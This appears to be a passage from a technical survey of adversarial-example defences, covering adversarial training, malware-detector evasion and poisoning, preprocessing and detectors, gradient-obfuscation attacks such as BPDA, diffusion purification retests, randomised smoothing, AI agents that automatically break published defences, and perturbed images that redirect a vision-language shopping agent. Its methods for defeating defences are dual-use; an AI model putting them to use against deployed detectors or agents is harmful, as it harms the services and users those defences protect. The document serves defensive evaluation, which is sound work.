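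Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 changes each pixel value by at most about 3% of its range. An L2 budget of 0.5 would let an attacker change a single value by half its range, 16 times as much.

Real attackers depart even further from the training budget. Training a phishing detector on faint perturbations does not prepare it for a missing logo, the most effective change that Ji and colleagues tried. Its developers could train it on pages without logos, but they would have to think of that trick first. The main challenge of adversarial training is choosing representative examples, according to Brink, van Stijn and colleagues in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO. They recommend repeating the training periodically with newly discovered attacks.

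### Malware detectors and deployed systems

A malware detector can be trained on many kinds of adversarial examples. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Kozák and Jureček, 2025) used seven programs that alter Windows software to fool a detector. Some change the largely unused header at the start of a file. Others add bytes in gaps or at the end, or insert whole sections copied from harmless software. A detector trained only on files with altered headers may not have learned to recognize files with inserted sections.

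Kozák and Jureček also reversed the attacks, altering harmless programs so that detectors flagged them as malware. These attacks succeeded about as often as attacks that disguise malware as harmless. Training a detector only on disguised malware would leave out these altered programs, and the false alarms could make customers stop trusting the detector.

Adversarial training works only if the labels are right, so collecting new examples from the field brings a further risk. An altered file added to the training set under the wrong label poisons the model. In Kozák and Jureček's poisoning tests, altered harmless programs did more damage than altered malware.

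The most informative test on a security product is still the one by Nasr and colleagues on Gmail's file-type model. Training against larger changes lowered accuracy on ordinary files too much, so Google chose the secret key instead.

There is little evidence that other companies use adversarial training in deployed systems. Brink and colleagues reviewed the academic literature on defences but did not test how well the defences work in practice. RobustBench makes adoption easier by letting anyone load a robust model with a few lines of code, but neither its leaderboard nor its download library shows whether anyone has deployed those models.

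## Tests of input preprocessing and detection

Input preprocessing changes an input before the model receives it, to remove or weaken any perturbation. It needs no retraining, so a company can put it in front of a model it already uses and avoid the expense of adversarial training. A detector sits in the same place but rejects suspicious inputs instead of cleaning them. Both approaches did well in early tests, but most of the defences that outside researchers later retested did badly.

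### What each transformation does to a perturbation

The simplest transformation reduces the number of colour levels by rounding each pixel's brightness to the nearest of a few permitted values. This can work for the four-pixel classifier, whose score is $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4$, where a positive score means class A. Suppose an image has brightnesses (0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and the defence rounds each one to the nearest multiple of 0.2.

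| Change to each pixel | Altered image | Score without rounding | Image after rounding | Score after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.2 (A) | (0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.2 (A) |
| 0.06 | (0.54, 0.46, 0.34, 0.46) | −0.04 (B) | (0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.2 (A) |
| 0.11 | (0.49, 0.51, 0.29, 0.51) | −0.24 (B) | (0.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6) | −0.6 (B) |

Rounding erases the change of 0.06. The change of 0.11 moves every pixel past the midpoint between two permitted values, so rounding enlarges it to 0.2.

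This image suits the defence because its pixels start exactly on permitted brightness values. A pixel at 0.52 would round to 0.4 instead of 0.6 if it fell by slightly more than 0.02. A photograph has many pixels that close to the midpoint between two permitted values, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can look for them.

JPEG compression also uses rounding, but it rounds the amounts of wave patterns in the picture instead of pixel values. It divides the picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of broad and fine patterns, and usually rounds the amounts of the fine patterns most heavily. Rounding may erase a faint perturbation, which changes these amounts only slightly.

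Smoothing replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. If a perturbation raises and lowers pixels by 0.04 in a checkerboard pattern, averaging over 3-by-3 squares shrinks the change to about 0.004. But if the perturbation raises a 50-by-50 square of pixels, as in Square Attack, smoothing leaves it almost intact except at the edges.

Random resizing relies on the attacker not knowing the exact input the model will receive. One published version resizes a photograph to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. This produces about 12,500 possible results, and a perturbation computed for one may not line up with the network's filters in another.

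The most elaborate method uses a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced a version called DiffPure. It first mixes the input $x$ with random noise $z$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,z,$$

where $a$ is a number between 0 and 1, and then has the diffusion model regenerate a clean picture from the result. A smaller $a$ means more noise. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the content of the picture.

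Noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of the brightness range is about eight times as large, per pixel, as a perturbation of 8/255, but it doesn't simply drown out the perturbation, because random changes mostly cancel in a sum while the attacker's changes add up. For a linear classifier with equally large weights and the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 picture, the perturbation would still move the score about seven times as far as the noise typically does. Much of the defense's effect must therefore come from the regeneration step.

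### Detectors and false alarms

A simple detector runs the model on the original input and on a transformed copy, and rejects the input if the two answers differ. In the rounding example, it would catch the change of 0.06, because the answer is B before rounding and A afterwards. It would accept the change of 0.11, because both answers are B. Other detectors check for unusual activity inside the network, or use a second model trained to distinguish altered inputs from ordinary ones.

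*From Pixels to Trajectory* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector called TRAIT. It keeps copies of the network from different points in training and measures how far each copy's output for an input differs from the final network's. The resulting sequence of differences tends to vary between ordinary and adversarial inputs. A separate model learns the sequences typical of ordinary inputs and rejects inputs whose sequences are unusual, so TRAIT needs no examples of attacks.

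Gao and colleagues report that TRAIT detected more than 97% of adversarial examples in every setting while rejecting 1% of ordinary inputs. But some of their results are slightly lower, such as a 95.74% detection rate for an attack on speech recognition.

Even a 1% false alarm rate can be a serious problem. Suppose a service receives ten million inputs a day and one in 10,000 is an attack. A detector with a 97% detection rate would catch 970 of the 1,000 attacks, but it would also reject about 100,000 legitimate inputs, so fewer than one rejection in 100 would be correct.

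### Hidden gradients

In early tests of preprocessing, researchers often ran a gradient attack on the defended model and counted failed attacks as evidence of robustness. But the attack may have failed only because the defence kept it from computing a useful gradient.

Rounding hides the gradient that an attacker would follow. A tiny change to a brightness of 0.6 leaves the rounded value at 0.6, so the slope is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the input. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits that the defences' developers had chosen.

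For defences like rounding and JPEG compression, they used a trick called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to see what the model answers, but computes the gradient as if the defence had passed the image through unchanged. If $g$ is the preprocessing and $f$ the model, the approximation is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla f \text{ evaluated at } g(x).$$

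This works because a useful transformation must leave ordinary pictures nearly unchanged. In the rounding example, the approximate gradient points in the right direction, so the attacker darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the other two. Rounding undoes the first two steps of 0.04, but after the third step each pixel has moved by 0.12 and the answer changes to B.

Random defences hide the gradient in a different way, because the gradient for one random resizing may be wrong for the next. The attacker can average over many of them instead:

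$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

Here each $t_i$ is one random transformation. Researchers use the same method to design stickers that work from many angles. The developers of the resizing defence had called an attack that accounted for many more of its possible transformations "computationally impossible", but an attacker needs only a sample of them at each step.

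A third group of defences passes the input through so many stages of computation that the gradient becomes almost zero or extremely large. One example is PixelDefend, an early purifier that uses a generative model to make an input look more like a typical picture.

The table shows how much the reported accuracy under attack fell. Thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a row of yes-or-no values, one for each threshold, recording whether the colour value exceeds it.

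| Defence | Images | Accuracy its developers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Strongest of five input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The two defences that did not hide gradients both used adversarial training, and their reported results held up. Combining defences could make a model less robust. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training appeared to keep 80% accuracy, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, compared with 47% for the plain adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The combined model had been trained against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one.

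Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs that something is wrong, such as an attack without gradients beating one that uses them, or an attack failing even when it may change the image without limit. Thermometer encoding had shown such a sign. Adversarial examples made for another model had reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger direct attack had left it at 80%.

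*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a defence can hide its gradients without showing the usual signs, so researchers were wrong to start treating the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound.

### Thirteen defences and adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs after a defence is complete, using everything they know about it. In 2017, hardly any papers on new defences included tests against adaptive attacks. By 2020 nearly all did, but the results were still unreliable.

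In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences and defeated all of them. In most cases, accuracy under attack fell to that of a model with no defence. The attacks used well-known tools and were simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. The usual problem was that the developers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence, without working out what would defeat their own.

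The team first read each defence's paper and code to work out which part mattered. They then looked for a loss that was easy to increase and that reliably brought the attack closer to success as it rose. Many of the original tests had used a loss that could reach its maximum without the model making an error. If the gradient was unhelpful, the team sometimes switched to an attack that did not need one.

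Detectors are often vulnerable to attack themselves. An attacker can pick a genuine picture from another class and alter the input until an inner layer of the network produces nearly the same output for both. A detector that relies on that layer then has little information to tell the altered input from a genuine one, and the classifier will probably give the input the other picture's label.

Some detectors fail even without this effort. Athalye and colleagues tested one that measures how far an input lies from its neighbours. It missed adversarial examples that the model misclassified with high confidence, although the attack had ignored the detector completely. (Its developers said that they had not intended it as a defence.)

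TRAIT has been tested against only a weak adaptive attack. Gao and colleagues added a term to the attacker's loss that rewards an ordinary-looking sequence of differences, and gave the attacker the saved copies of the network. When they required a close match, only 3.3% of attempts fooled the classifier, and TRAIT still detected 95.2% of those. However, the attack used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. It is difficult to fool the classifier and produce an ordinary-looking sequence in one step, and an attack with hundreds of steps might do much better.

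### Retests of diffusion purification

Diffusion purification is harder to test than rounding because it runs a large network many times for each input. The exact gradient passes through all of those runs, and storing them takes more memory than most researchers have. The DiffPure paper used an approximate gradient and reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Treating the defence as if it did nothing also works poorly against diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests this is because smoothing and JPEG leave a clean picture close to the original, while a diffusion purifier makes larger, structured changes even to clean pictures.

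Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether standard attacks were suitable for this type of defence, and several teams have since reported lower scores for it. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed exact gradients by saving only the intermediate images and recomputing each stage when needed. This roughly doubles the computing time but keeps memory use constant.

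The table compares their results with those from approximate gradients. The energy-based purifier makes about 1,500 small, partly random changes to a picture, which move it towards pictures that its model scores as more typical.

| Purifier and classifier | Images and budget | Accuracy, approximate gradients | Accuracy, exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, wide network | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.64% | 42.75% |
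| Energy-based purifier, wide network | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.80% | 6.08% |
| DiffPure, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 40.93% | 22% |
| DiffPure, wide ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 44.39% | 34% |

The ImageNet results come from only 100 pictures, so they could be off by 8 or 9 points either way. The CIFAR-10 results, from 510 pictures, are more reliable. A purifier in front of an ordinary classifier does much better than no defence, but its 42.75% accuracy is far below the roughly 75% that the best adversarially trained networks keep.

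Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers count successful attacks. The DiffAttack paper had already reported that its attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack and averaged the model's answers over 50 purifications of each altered picture, accuracy was 61.57%. Some pictures had fooled the model after one random purification but not after most others.

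Whether an attack that succeeds only on some random runs of the purifier should count as a success depends on the service. If the service purifies each input once and lets people try again, an altered picture that works only some of the time will probably get through eventually. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that testing each picture only once understates this risk. Averaging over many purifications removes most of the randomness but multiplies the computation needed. Limiting repeated queries can also help, and doesn't require changing the purifier.

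Some of the remaining robustness comes from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attackers who know which random numbers the purifier will use, and concluded that purifiers resist attacks more by avoiding the attack's chosen direction than by removing the perturbation.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) go further in *DiffBreak*, arguing that an attacker can steer the diffusion model itself into producing adversarial pictures. They also designed an attack that makes broad, gradual changes, which a diffusion model has difficulty telling from natural content. In the tests reported in *TARO* (2026), this attack reduced accuracy with two standard diffusion purifiers to 0% on CIFAR-10. TARO, a newer purifier, resisted the attack much better. The attack limits how different the picture looks, not how much each pixel changes, so the 0% is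 not directly comparable with the 42.75%.

### AI agents that break published defences

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need careful adjustment by hand. By 2025, AI agents could do part of this work.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents can write attacks on published image defences when given the defences' code. It includes 51 defences in code written by the original researchers or other people, and 24 that experts had rewritten as clear exercises for a self-study course. An agent receives 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and succeeds if its attack cuts the defended model's accuracy to less than half of that model's accuracy on unaltered images.

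| Agent | Exercises broken | Real code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest group of agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The low success rate on real code is a poor measure of how strong those defences are. In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences running in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and defeated 11 with projected gradient descent. No agent in that version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old release of the TensorFlow software library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that the release lacked.

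The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help it much.

These models are now well behind the best available, and AI agents have become much better at debugging old code, so an agent could probably break a larger share of the defences today. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have also developed new white-box attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods. A company can use the same kind of agent to test its own preprocessing before an attacker does.

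### Randomised smoothing and its proof

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of weak tests because it comes with a proof. The service adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. For a model $f$, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big),$$

where each value in $\eta$ is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) traces the idea to two papers from 2019, by Lécuyer and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues.

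Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that the model puts in the most common class, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the share in the runner-up. *Position* (2025) gives the certified radius as

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. No perturbation with an L2 norm below $r$ can change the smoothed answer, whatever attack produced it.

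Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25, $p_A$ is 0.9 and $p_B$ is 0.1. Then $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is −1.28, so the radius is 0.32.

The proof works because a small perturbation barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. The worst case for the defender is a flat decision boundary at right angles to the perturbation. In that case, a perturbation of length $d$ reduces the share for class A to

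$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\Big).$$

With $d = 0.2$, the share falls from 90% to about 68%, and A still wins. The share reaches 50% only at $d = 0.32$. A more complicated boundary cannot make it fall faster.

A radius of 0.32 is small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it allows a change of about 1.5 grey levels per value. The usual budget of 8/255 allows eight levels per value, for a total L2 length of up to 1.74. For a photograph of 150,528 values, the same 0.32 radius allows only about a fifth of a grey level per value. More noise would increase $\sigma$ but make the copies harder to classify, which lowers $p_A$.

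The service has to estimate $p_A$ from a limited number of copies, and this step takes most of the computation. The table assumes that $\sigma$ is 0.25, every copy gets the same label, and the confidence level is 99.9%.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.966 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

If one run of the model takes a millisecond, running it on 100,000 copies of a single picture takes 100 seconds. That is practical for a laboratory test but not for a busy email filter.

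*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) proposes a method (LBS) that replaces most of the sampling with calculation and is nearly ten times as fast. Its results use the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all changes. An L1 budget of 1 lets an attacker change one value by its full range, or all 3,072 values by about a twelfth of a grey level each. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated.

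| L1 radius on CIFAR-10 | Certified accuracy, earlier method | Certified accuracy, LBS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.8% | 86.1% |
| 1.0 | 59.4% | 85.0% |
| 2.0 | 43.7% | 82.7% |
| 3.0 | 29.2% | 81.0% |

Both columns use uniform noise, and the earlier model was trained on noisy pictures. The improvement is striking, but LBS treats the network as linear around each input, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found that gradients can change a great deal over the length of an adversarial perturbation. If the linear approximation is poor for some picture, the certificate for that picture may not hold.

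A certificate can also understate robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested network intrusion detectors and found that measured robustness exceeded the certified level every time, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of that gap may arise because the attack was computed on a different model and then transferred.

*Position* argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. The phishing evidence is one reason to agree, since deleting a logo is a far larger change than any radius in these tables covers.

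### Attackers who do not know about the defence

Preprocessing helps most against an attacker who has not planned for it. This is realistic when someone computes a perturbation on a public model and sends it to a product whose other software is secret.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a shopping agent based on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent looks at a web page with five products and picks the one the user asked for. The attacker controls the photograph of a wrong product and alters its pixel values by up to 64/255 each so that the agent picks that product instead. Changes this large are visible, but people could still recognise the products.

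The table gives the share of 60 attacked pages on which the agent still chose correctly. In the first case, the attacker knew the agent's model but not the defence. In the second, the attacker computed the perturbation through the defence.

| Defence | Accuracy lost on unaltered pages | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
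| Diffusion purifier | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The diffusion purifier clearly helped against the unaware attacker. JPEG hardly helped, because one of the attacks had already fooled the agent on 37 of the 60 pages with no defence, which leaves an accuracy of at most 38%. Websites routinely shrink and compress uploaded photographs, so Lin and colleagues had designed some of the perturbations to survive this. An attacker may therefore be prepared for JPEG without knowing that the agent uses it as a defence.

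As in any test of this kind, the results for attackers who know about the defense are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them. The 80.8% figure is encouraging, but DiffPure's 70.64% also looked encouraging at first.

JPEG compression was more useful against fainter changes. On photographs containing text, with a budget of 8/255, the agent kept 22.8% accuracy without a defence and 57.1% with strong compression (quality 20). The attacks included one prepared for compression this strong. Without that attack, the agent kept 66.9% with the same compression. With the diffusion purifier, it kept 87.6% even when that attack was included.

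Lin and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with a Qwen3-VL model, in which mild JPEG compression cut an attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%. When the attacker accounted for the compression, the rate rose to 53.3%.

The accuracy lost to purification and the time it takes depend heavily on how a company sets it up. Many diffusion purifiers first shrink the input to 256 by 256 pixels. This made small text unreadable and lowered the agent's accuracy on unaltered photographs by 35.7 points. Cleaning the full-size picture in overlapping tiles cut the loss to 4.0 points, but only when the agent took a majority vote over 20 purified copies. Each copy took 1.41 seconds on a high-end processor, so one photograph would take about 28 seconds if the copies ran one after another.
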